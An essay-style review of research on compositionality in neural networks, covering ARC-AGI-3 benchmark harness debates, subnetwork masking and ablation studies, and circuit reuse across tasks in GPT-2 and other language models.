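OpenAI reported the 38.3% itself and may have used a different set of games. ARC Prize tested Astra on games not released to the public and reported the two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses were different. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

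Whether a harness is fair depends on what it supplies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had built for that game and that contained human solutions, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out such harnesses but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning resembles the pencil and paper in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, because it adds working space but no rules about the game. People remember their earlier moves too, so the 99.9% seems the better figure for comparing Astra with people. The Standard scores are better for comparing models with one another.

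Even verified scores on unpublished games don't rule out training on similar ones. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect these results if its training had covered common types of game, though nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training contained.

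ARC Prize also reports that Astra described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. If those notes determine its moves, the network and its notes together are manipulating symbols, much as a person does with algebra on paper. An experimenter could test this by changing one rule in the notes between moves and seeing whether Astra plays by the changed rule. If it does, that would show that the network can follow written symbols, but not whether there are variables inside the network itself.

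## Cutting out the subnetwork for one part of a task

If a network solves problems by combining symbols, it should contain parts that do different things. A network that checks two conditions, for example, might have a separate group of weights for each. Researchers look for such parts by disabling one part of the network (ablation) or by keeping one part and disabling everything else.

### Four tests for a concept

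Lovering and Pavlick tested neural networks against Fodor's 1998 criteria for concepts. According to Fodor, concepts must apply to things in the world, combine into more complex concepts, and act as causes in thinking. The networks had learned made-up names for classes of image, such as "dax" for smooth-edged ovals in a horizontal layout.

| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The network names images by the right visible features | Passed |
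| Reusability | One detector finds an ingredient, such as "vertical", whatever it is combined with | Passed |
| Modularity | Removing one ingredient from the activations leaves the others readable | Mostly passed |
| Causal role | Removing an ingredient affects the names that depend on it | Failed |

The networks named about 98% of the images correctly. In a harder version of the grounding test, each class nearly always had its own colour during training, so a network could learn that daxes were red and ignore their shape. When colour no longer matched the class, networks that had trained on other images first still got about 75% right, far above chance.

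Lovering and Pavlick tested reusability by training probes, simple classifiers that read an ingredient from a network's activations. A probe might learn to recognise layouts using only images of smooth ovals, then be tested on images of rectangles. Probes trained this narrowly were correct about 75% of the time, and those trained on most of the classes did better.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the failed causal test matters most. Removing the less prominent traces of an ingredient as well didn't help, because this also damaged the other ingredients. One explanation is that the networks also had a separate item for each combination, such as "horizontal oval", and used only those items to choose a name. Such an item would resemble Fodor and Pylyshyn's "A&B" node.

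The network might still have built the combinations from the ingredients in earlier layers. Probes could recognise the ingredients in earlier layers than the complete classes. But if a network builds "dax" from "oval", mistaking an oval for a rectangle should also make it choose the wrong class, and the two kinds of mistake rarely matched until the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick consider this mismatch inconclusive, because a network that can't tell the shapes apart may guess differently each time.

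### Learning which weights to keep

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, avoided probes by searching for weights that could do part of a task by themselves. The search has five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a score that sets the probability of keeping it, starting at 90%.
3. Choose weights at random according to these probabilities, set the others to zero, and run the network on one part of the task.
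4. Adjust the scores to make correct answers more likely, while a penalty pushes every score down.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then keep the weights whose probability has ended above 50%.

The formula that turns a score into a probability is

P(keep) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

so a score of 2.2 gives 90% and a score of −2.2 gives 10%. The result is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that says which weights stay. The mask can only keep a weight or remove it, because a mask that could also make weights larger or smaller might change what the network computes.

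Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add and multiply two-digit numbers, giving only the last two digits of the answer, with an extra input specifying the operation. They then trained one mask on addition and another on multiplication. The masks shared more weights in the layers nearest the input and output than in the layers between them, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

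They also tested each subnetwork on the other operation. In a feedforward network, which passes information through its layers once, in order, the subnetwork for addition usually added even when the input called for multiplication. In a recurrent network, the subnetworks tended to give invalid answers, which suggests the two operations were more intertwined.

### One adder or two

Having different weights for different operations is only half of what one would expect from a symbolic system. It should also use the same part whenever it needs the same operation, as the rule "third item = first item" serves every syllable. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training networks to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The feedforward network gave these results:

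| Weights kept | a + b correct | c + d correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |

The 1% is expected, since the mask for a + b can drop the connections to c and d. In the last row, removing the weights needed for a + b lowered accuracy on c + d only to 94%. If the network had one adder for both sums, this should have ruined c + d too, so the network seems to have learned addition twice.

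Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle to sharing an adder. The network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same form, which is hard in an ordinary network because the weights that move information also transform it.

They found a similar lack of reuse with SCAN, the language of commands such as "jump twice". They first trained networks on a random selection of commands, so the networks could already combine "jump" with other words. Then they trained a mask on "jump" by itself and the combinations of the other verbs. The remaining subnetwork did much worse on combinations such as "jump twice". If the network had used a general rule for "twice", the mask should have kept both that rule, which the other verbs needed, and the meaning of "jump", so the subnetwork should have been able to translate "jump twice". In the recurrent network, the mask had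 removed almost half of the final layer's weights for producing JUMP.

Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks had probably learned patterns that predicted when to output JUMP rather than reusable rules. They saw the same problem in networks trained on school mathematics, where masks trained on easy problems removed weights that were necessary for harder problems of the same kind.

The penalty on keeping weights may exaggerate this failure. A network could have both a general rule for handling verbs and a shortcut for "jump" by itself. Since the mask only had to preserve "jump" by itself, it could keep the shortcut and cut the connection between "jump" and the general rule. Csordás and colleagues also trained masks on whole sets of commands and didn't look for the weights behind a single operation such as "twice".

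### Separating "inside" from "contact"

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for individual operations. They trained each network on a rule of the form

C = SR₁ & SR₂

A subroutine (SR) here is a condition that is either true or false. In one task, SR₁ was "one shape is inside another" and SR₂ was "the two shapes are in contact". The network saw four images, three of which met both conditions, and had to pick the odd one out. It turned each image into a list of numbers and chose the image whose list was least similar to the others. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

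A network could check the two conditions separately and combine the results, which Lepori and colleagues call a structurally compositional solution. It could also learn a single template of what a touching inner shape looks like, with no separate test for either condition, so the conditions are entangled.

To find a subnetwork for "inside", they froze the trained network and learned a mask on puzzles where only "inside" mattered. Their method multiplies each weight by

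1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

where s is the weight's score and β grows during training. When β is 1, a score of 0.1 gives 0.52 and a score of −0.1 gives 0.48. By the time β reaches 200, the results are almost exactly 1 and 0, so every weight is either in or out. A penalty on the number of weights keeps the subnetwork small.

Lepori and colleagues then tested the subnetwork alone, and then the rest of the network, on two sets of puzzles. Each puzzle had four images, three of which showed one shape inside another and touching it. In the "inside" puzzles, the shapes in the fourth image touched, but neither was inside the other. In the "contact" puzzles, one shape in the fourth image was inside the other without touching it.

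The invented scores below show what to expect from a mask for "inside". Each difference is the "inside" score minus the "contact" score, in percentage points.

| Type of network | Subnetwork alone: inside, contact | Difference | Rest of the network: inside, contact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 95%, 30% | +65 | 30%, 90% | −60 |
| Entangled | 70%, 70% | 0 | 45%, 45% | 0 |

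In the compositional network, the subnetwork can judge "inside" but is close to guessing on "contact". When it is removed, the rest of the network can judge "contact" but is close to guessing on "inside". In the entangled network, both conditions depend on the same weights, so accuracy falls equally on both.

### A mask can create a function

A network without separate parts could still produce the +65, because a mask can create a function that the original network didn't have. Suppose four untrained weights of 3, −2, 1 and 5 connect the same input to the same output. Together they multiply the input by 7. A mask that keeps only the 3 and the 1 gives a subnetwork that multiplies by 4, although the original network had no separate part for multiplying by 4. A network with millions of weights has far more subnetworks to choose from.

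As a control, Lepori and colleagues trained masks on networks with random weights. These masks also produced subnetworks that did better on the condition they were trained on than on the other one. For ResNet50, the convolutional network that was their main image model, they tested three rules with two conditions each, and none of the six subnetwork results from trained networks differed reliably from the random ones. So for these networks, finding a subnetwork that does better on one condition is almost no evidence that the network handles the two conditions with separate parts.

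Removing the subnetwork is a better test. After removal, the random ResNet50 networks fell to chance on both conditions, so the difference between conditions was about 0. Random versions of BERT-Small, a small transformer that reads sentences, often did better on the condition that the mask had targeted than on the other. The opposite would be expected if separate parts of the network handled the two conditions.

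### Which networks had separate parts

Lepori and colleagues tested three networks of each type on each rule. A third condition for images was "number", which meant that an image had the same number of shapes as the other images. That number changed from puzzle to puzzle.

The tasks for BERT-Small used sentences instead of images. In one task, the two conditions were a singular subject and a singular verb. Three sentences met both conditions, such as "the farmer near the parent is old", and the fourth did not. Other tasks used plural sentences, or pronouns such as "himself" and the nouns they refer to.

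Almost all the trained networks solved their tasks more than 99% of the time. One ResNet50 reached only 75.9% on "inside and contact". Lepori and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of size and training settings for a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to images, but it never reached 90% on any rule. Its best scores were 46% for "inside and contact", 54% for "inside and number", and 86% for "contact and number". They therefore left it out, so their image results come only from convolutional networks.

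The subnetworks alone did better on their own condition in every case. The results after removing the subnetworks were much less consistent. The table shows whether the difference was reliably different from zero for ResNet50 and for Wide ResNet50, a larger version. The last column shows whether ResNet50 also differed reliably from random networks.

| Rule | Condition removed | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 | ResNet50 compared with random |
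|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and contact | Inside | No | No | No |
| Inside and contact | Contact | No | Yes | No |
| Inside and number | Inside | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inside and number | Number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contact and number | Contact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contact and number | Number | No | No | No |

BERT-Small did better. Three of its four conditions, all except the verb, gave reliable differences after removal. All four differed from random networks, but this is weak evidence about the verb, because even a difference of zero would differ from random networks that tended in the opposite direction.

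Eight of the 16 removal results were reliable. Lepori and colleagues conclude that many networks implement at least some conditions in separate subnetworks. This seems right for ResNet50 on "inside and number" and for most of the language conditions, but it is doubtful for "inside and contact", the example they use to explain the method. The tests used only three networks per task, so they may have missed some real differences.

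The "contact and number" networks had a part for "contact" whose removal did selective damage, but no such part for "number". Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network handled "contact" in a small subnetwork and "number" more diffusely. Their weight counts for ResNet50 don't support the word "small". In two of the three networks, the masks for "contact" kept roughly 16 and 25 times as many weights as the masks for "number".

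There may also be no single set of weights for "number". Lepori and colleagues trained three masks for each condition on one "inside and number" network and compared them. For "inside", at least 96% of the weights that appeared in any of the three masks appeared in all three, in every layer compared. For "number", the overlap ranged from 13% to 52%. Several different subnetworks could therefore perform the "number" part of the task, and each training run found a different one.

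Lepori and colleagues' choice of search settings may also have favoured finding separate parts. For each trained network and condition, they tried 24 combinations of settings, including how much of the network to mask. Among those that produced an accurate subnetwork, they chose the one that gave the clearest compositional pattern when the subnetwork was removed. They then applied the settings chosen for the trained networks to the random networks, which might have come closer to the same pattern with a search of their own.

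Finally, Lepori and colleagues compared these networks with ones first trained on something else. BERT-Small networks first trained on general text developed separate parts more consistently, although two of them failed to learn one of the pronoun tasks. For ResNet50, earlier training made no clear difference. However, ResNet50's earlier training used only images from the same experiment and taught the network to recognise altered versions of an image as the same. The contrast may therefore come from the kind of earlier training rather than a difference between language and vision.

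### Joining subnetworks together

If subnetworks are real parts, we should be able to combine them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried this in *Circuit Compositions* with a transformer that had learned ten ways of editing a string of symbols. Their masks select activations and don't change the weights. They replace every activation outside the mask with its average value, so it no longer carries information about the particular input.

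They first checked that the method could find a known circuit. They wrote programs for four of the operations and compiled each one into transformer weights, so they knew which units carried out the operation. The masks recovered all of those units. This is good evidence that the method can find an existing circuit, though a compiled network is probably much tidier than a trained one.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined masks by keeping every activation that appeared in either one. Here is what four of the operations do to the string ABC:

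| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat | ABCABC |
| Reverse | CBA |
| Echo | ABCC |
| Copy | ABC |

Mondorf and colleagues combined the circuits for "repeat" and "reverse", and the combined circuit performed "echo" correctly 78% of the time, though neither circuit could perform it alone. Combining the circuits for "swap", which exchanges the first and last symbols, and "reverse" gave 33% accuracy on "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end. This second combination also lowered accuracy on "reverse" itself, from 96% with the "reverse" circuit alone to 45%.

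In ordinary composition, the output of one operation becomes the input of the next, so repeating ABC and then reversing the result would give CBACBA. Combining the two masks instead gives ABCC, the output of "echo". The full network had also learned "echo" in training, and combining two masks restores more of that network, perhaps including enough of its original circuit for "echo". To check for this, an experimenter could add an equally large set of activations from an unrelated operation and see whether "echo" still returns.

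Mondorf and colleagues suggest adding the second circuit may shift the first one's activations towards a task the model can already do. They also acknowledge that their masks may omit some of the activations an operation uses. Setting activations to zero instead of their average produced noticeably different circuits, so the circuit identified depends partly on how the experimenter disables the rest of the network.

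Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) study a more literal kind of composition in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. They trained a small feedforward network to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with the numbers written in binary. They added a penalty during training to limit the number of connections it used.

Shi and colleagues set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much each answer changed. For each operation, they then kept at most the top quarter of the weights in each layer, rather than learning a mask. This makes it harder to create a function by accident, because the selection never optimises the subnetwork's accuracy.

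They then connected the subnetworks in two ways, without any retraining. For a = 2 and b = 3, the calculations would be

a(a + b): 2 + 3 = 5, then 2 × 5 = 10

a² + ab: 2² = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6, then 4 + 6 = 10

With the two strongest penalties reported for this test, both arrangements did at least as well as the full network did on a(a + b). The subnetwork for addition could add a and b directly from the input, and could also add the results of two other subnetworks. This kind of reuse was missing from the double addition experiment.

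However, the researchers did the routing themselves. They decided which subnetwork to run first, turned its output back into clean binary digits, and fed those digits into the next one. Csordás and colleagues had identified routing as the hard part, and these results don't show that a network can learn it. The scores also count individual binary digits, so partly right answers earn credit, and even random digits would earn some. The original training included a(a + b), so the network as a whole was not doing anything new.

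Without the training penalty, the parts were less separate: the subnetworks were larger and preserved their operations less completely. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) links compositionality to a network's depth and connections, and introduces a way of removing connections that encourages compositional circuits. A network that has separate parts after such treatment may not have had them before.

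### Whether separate parts help with new combinations

Csordás and colleagues and Lepori and colleagues both found some specialised subnetworks, so their results disagree less than *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) suggests by calling the evidence mixed. Csordás and colleagues also tested for reuse and found almost none. Each of Lepori and colleagues' networks learned only one rule, so a subnetwork for "inside" never had to work with "contact" in one task and "number" in another. Its existence shows that the network divided up a task, but not that the subnetwork would keep its function in other combinations.

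The rules were also too simple to require variables for roles. "Inside and contact" means the same as "contact and inside", but "John loves the girl" doesn't mean the same as "the girl loves John". A network could have perfectly separate detectors for "John", "girl" and "loves" and still be unable to represent who loves whom. Lovering and Pavlick's classes have the same limitation.

A failed search also doesn't prove that a network lacks separate parts, because the experimenter has to decide in advance which parts to look for. A network might solve "inside and contact" by measuring the gap between two outlines and the direction in which one curves around the other. A search for "inside" could then fail even though the network has separate parts for measuring the gap and the direction.

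A network may fail on new combinations even when it has the expected parts. Lepori and colleagues give the example of a system that represents colour and shape separately but labels a blue circle red because it assigns blue a low probability. They leave the relationship between separate parts and generalisation for future work.

Later studies have tried to make networks modular and examined the effects. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that modular connections promote generalisation to new combinations. In its experiments, the modules learned the component functions of a task, apart from differences in scale. But *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) argues that dividing a network into components doesn't reliably produce specialised functions, and that the components also need a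 way to coordinate. This need for coordination resembles the routing problem that Csordás and colleagues described.

An experimenter could train many networks on the same rules, withholding some combinations, and use learned masks to find and remove each network's subnetwork for one condition. The experimenter would then measure how selectively each network loses that condition, and compare this with how well the intact network handles the withheld combinations. If the networks with the most separable parts also did best on those combinations, that would suggest the parts matter for generalisation. If they did no better, having separate parts would be weak evidence that a network can use them systematically.

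## Circuits shared between tasks in language models

A language model does many tasks with one set of weights, unlike Lepori and colleagues' single-rule networks, so researchers can check whether the same parts serve several tasks. They usually compare circuits, the sets of components they identify by experiment as responsible for a behaviour.

### Two tasks in GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the name task, one sentence introduces Matthew and Robert, and the next begins "Robert gave a ring to". The model should continue with "Matthew", the indirect object, and it preferred the right name every time. In the colour task, the prompt gives a solved example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of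 the pencil. The model always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among them.

Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits with path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching of one attention head changes everything that depends on it, so it can't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through later heads. Path patching lets the copied activations reach only the components the experimenter chooses. They first found the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, then the heads that affected those, and so on.

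A head "attends to" the positions from which it takes most of its information. The two circuits have similar steps:

| Step | Name task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice | Mostly the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice |
| Use the repetition | Inhibition heads make later heads attend less to "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about |
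| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Matthew" to the output | Mostly the same mover heads copy "blue" |

The name task also uses a "negative mover" head, which makes "Robert" less likely as the next word.

The two circuits share 25 of their 32 distinct heads, or 78%. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover are only in the name circuit, and the three content gatherers are only in the colour circuit. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of heads of these sizes would share about two.

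Merullo and colleagues tested the content gatherer heads by preventing them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing would give. Doing the same to three other heads in the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

### Making one circuit work like the other

The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they attended to all the colours, including the right one, so they didn't help the model choose between them. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover.

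The increase is less impressive because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover makes the model less likely to output whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours directly suppresses the wrong answers.

The effect of the inhibition heads on the mover heads is better evidence of reuse. As expected from the name circuit, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours (by 8.7 percentage points on average) and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The connection between the two kinds of head therefore seems to work the same way for colours as for names, as it would if it were a part that keeps its function when combined with different parts.

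However, GPT-2 Medium didn't make this connection work for colours on its own. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about the question reaches the inhibition heads too late to be used. Whatever the reason, a reasoner with a general rule for eliminating candidates should be able to apply it to colours as well as names.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied the signal that passes between these heads in GPT-2 Small. They replaced the output of an inhibition head with a single adjustable signal taken from the model's weights. Adjusting it one way suppressed the first name in the sentence, and the other way suppressed the second, whatever the names were. They found that a related mechanism helps the model pick out items from a list by position, and adjusting it often raised accuracy on a list-recall task by more than 20%. Changing the signal had a predictable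 effect in both tasks, which goes beyond finding the same heads in two circuits.

### How much overlap to expect

Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the name task, so the 78% isn't an estimate of how much two tasks typically share.

They also examined two less similar tasks: completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible year, and naming a country's capital. Of the 18 components in the circuit for years, 3 (17%) also belonged to the name circuit and 4 (22%) to the colour circuit. Of the 16 components in the circuit for capitals, 4 (25%) appeared in both the name and colour circuits. By comparison, the name and colour circuits share 86 to 89% of their components with each other.

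All four components shared with the capitals circuit were mover heads. This overlap was also expected, because mover heads can copy a capital city to the output just as they copy a name. It supports the idea that GPT-2 Medium reuses parts when tasks need them, though two extra tasks are a small sample.

The two circuits shared fewer heads in larger versions of GPT-2. When Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each answer, the name and colour tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of XL's important heads for the name task still acted as mover heads in the colour task, though they weren't among that task's top ten. A larger model may have several heads that can perform the same function, so counting shared heads could miss similarities between its circuits.

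### One head with different outputs

Counting shared heads can also exaggerate similarity, because one head may do different things in different tasks. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that give an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". For each attention head, they identified the words its output promoted most strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads promoted words describing the task, such as "cities" and "towns", instead of the answer, "Tokyo". They call these lexical task heads.

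Across 17 simple tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads, which are only part of the circuit. A head counted if, for at least a tenth of the prompts, one of its top ten words was on a list of words describing the task. Earlier research had found another kind of head that represents the task, and those heads mostly differed between instructions and examples.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the shared heads served the same function for instructions and examples. They recorded the heads' average activations on either instructions or examples, and patched them into bare prompts such as "Japan:" that the model had got wrong. Activations from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Activations of the same heads from a related task, "The currency used in Japan is", did not have the same effect. The heads accounted for 10% to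 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

The head that promoted "cities" in the capitals task promoted "companies" when the model had to name the maker of a product. Whether this is reuse depends on how one describes the head's function. The head does the same thing in both tasks if its function is to indicate the kind of answer required, a variable that can have the value "city" or "company", but not if its function is to indicate cities.

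Yang and colleagues' results on computer code fit the second description. One head promoted "Python" for Python problems and "JavaScript" for JavaScript problems, and strengthening the Python heads made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time. For the country prompts, a clearer test would be to patch in the currency activations and check whether the model answers "yen", because a failure to answer "Tokyo" shows only that the activations differ.

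### Parts that every task needs

Circuits for two tasks may overlap because the model needs the same components for almost everything, rather than because it solves both tasks in the same way. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) argue that Merullo and colleagues, among others, had not distinguished between these explanations.

They tested five models with roughly three to four billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic such as "true and (false or true)", the name task, a multiple-choice colour task, and easy and hard science questions. (The science questions come from a benchmark also called ARC, which has nothing to do with Chollet's puzzles.)

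Li and Subramani propose that a circuit should be consistent and specific. It is consistent if the same components recur across examples of a task. It is specific if it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks, so that removing it harms its own task more than removing those other circuits would.

They scored every component on 1,000 examples of each task and kept the top 10% for each example. The task's circuit consisted of the components that made the cut in at least half of the examples. Consistency is the average share of an example's top components that belong to this circuit. For specificity, they calculated

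gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing the other tasks' circuits

Suppose that removing a model's addition circuit lowers its accuracy on addition by 70 percentage points, and that removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 69 points on average. The gap is 1 point, so the addition circuit is hardly more important for addition than the others are. If removing the others lowered accuracy by only 10 points on average, the gap would be 60 points.

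Li and Subramani did this at two levels. At the coarser level, the components were feedforward blocks, the parts of a transformer's layers that process each position separately, and attention heads. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 of these components. At the finer level, they were the individual neurons inside feedforward blocks, and each model had at least 229,000 of them. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effect of patching each component without a separate model run for each one.

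| Level and method | Consistency (median) | Extra accuracy lost compared with random removal | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

The third column is a percentage of the model's original accuracy. The component-level circuits were consistent but not specific, while the neuron-level circuits were specific but few of their neurons recurred across examples. Replacing the removed activations with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

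### How much the missing specificity shows

The small gap with EAP-IG is unsurprising because the component-level circuits were so large. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit contained about 24 of the model's 26 feedforward blocks, and in Llama 3.2 3B it contained all 28. A model that has lost nearly all these blocks will probably fail at any task. The comparison with random removal was also compromised, because too few blocks remained outside the circuits to make a matching random set. The 56% in the table may therefore be too high.

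Smaller circuits could be more specific. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. The average gap for RelP came mostly from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. It was close to zero in the other three.

In another test, Li and Subramani removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. Removing addition's components cut the model's accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, the removal hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. So addition seems to have some components of its own, but the method didn't find comparable ones for the other five tasks.

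These results still count strongly against treating overlap alone as evidence of a shared concept. With EAP-IG, the circuits for Boolean logic and the name task were identical in the Gemma models. It would be implausible to conclude from this that a model evaluates "true and (false or true)" the same way it decides who received a ring.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six of Li and Subramani's circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were feedforward blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, and counting a head like that as a shared concept would be misleading. Components shared this widely are less of a problem for Merullo and colleagues, who counted only attention heads in the name and colour circuits, found much less overlap with other tasks, and tested the inhibition heads' effect directly.

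The neuron-level results are harder to interpret because low consistency may not mean that the model uses a different method for each example. If a model stores a variable's current value in its activations, different neurons may be active for "Matthew" and "Robert" even though the model applies the same rule.

The name task may be an example of this. Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B using features, which are patterns of activation that a separate network had learned to pick out. Removing the features that recurred across examples left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the right name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ between examples. Stored links between particular words could produce the same results,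 so these results aren't evidence for a variable either.

### How the method affects the overlap

Li and Subramani measured overlap as Merullo and colleagues did for their 78%, dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. The methods EAP-IG and RelP found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The method therefore affected the circuit more than the task did, so the percentage of shared components depends on the method as well as the model.

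The measured overlap also depends on the cut-off for including heads in a circuit. *K-MSHC* (2025) reports that grammar and arithmetic circuits in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model overlapped by about 20% when weaker heads were included, but that the strongest heads hardly overlapped. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw new examples of the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests that giving more weight to important connections might reveal a stable core.

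Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a core of shared connections in circuits for a simple copying task. Given "A B C D … A B C", a model had to predict D. The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five models. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one group of tokens usually also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

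Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue, and the tests found different circuits with different functions. Their result supports the same caution about GPT-2 XL. Two circuits with few components in common may still do the same thing, because a model can produce the same result in several ways and a search may keep only one of them.

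### The controls a claim of reuse needs

Overlap between the circuits for two tasks is good evidence that a model reuses a concept only if researchers exclude components that almost every task needs and show that the remaining shared components do the same job in both tasks. Comparing the two circuits with circuits for unrelated tasks helps identify the components to exclude. Researchers can then change the remaining shared components and check whether the model's outputs on both tasks change as predicted.

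Researchers should also use one task to choose which part of the network to study, then keep that choice fixed when they test it on the other task. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this with Pythia-410M, a small language model. In the first task, the balance of two repeated symbols shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no", and they chose eight attention heads that affected this shift. They then removed those heads while the model read sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and answered whether one state had more support than the other. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random sets of heads from the same layers.

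The random sets make it unlikely that removing any eight heads would have had the same effect. But both tasks required a yes or no answer, so the heads might be involved in answering yes-or-no questions in general. Removing them during a yes-or-no task that doesn't involve weighing evidence would help rule this out.

Excluding general machinery could also remove some of the parts that matter most for symbolic reasoning. An operation that retrieves the value of a variable would be useful for addition, logic and the name task, so Li and Subramani's specificity test would count against it. One of the heads shared by all six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B may perform this operation. It attended to the digits in addition problems, the truth values in logic problems and the names in the name task, though its attention alone doesn't show what it did with them.

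Li and Subramani suggest that training may lead models to develop reusable operations, and that this reuse could help them generalise. For example, a model may be able to learn from examples in a prompt because it uses the same operations to retrieve and bind information in new contexts. They leave open whether models that reuse more of a circuit also do better on related tasks.

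## Whether reused parts carry over to new tasks

If a network has a part it can reuse across tasks, it should quickly learn a new task that needs that part. Testing transfer might therefore show what a network has learned, without anyone having to find the part first. Psychologists have long reasoned this way about animals. In 1948 Edward Tolman observed that animals that had wandered around a maze later learned routes between points in it faster, and he concluded that they had already learned a map.

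### Two ways to compute 2x + 2

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, explains the test with a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double each number and then add 2, or add 1 and then double, or it might just have memorised four answers. All three methods give the same outputs for these numbers, but they need different numbers of changes to produce a new set of answers:

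| Method | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Double, then add 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Add 1, then double | 2 | 1 |
| Four memorised answers | 4 | 4 |

A network that doubles first can reach 4x + 2 by multiplying by 4 instead of 2. One that adds first would also have to add 0.5 instead of 1. So the first network should learn 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, the second should learn 4x + 4 faster, and a network that memorised its answers should learn both equally fast. Similarly, in the ABA task, the variables solver could switch to ABB by changing "first item" to "second item" in its rule, while the links solver would need four new links.

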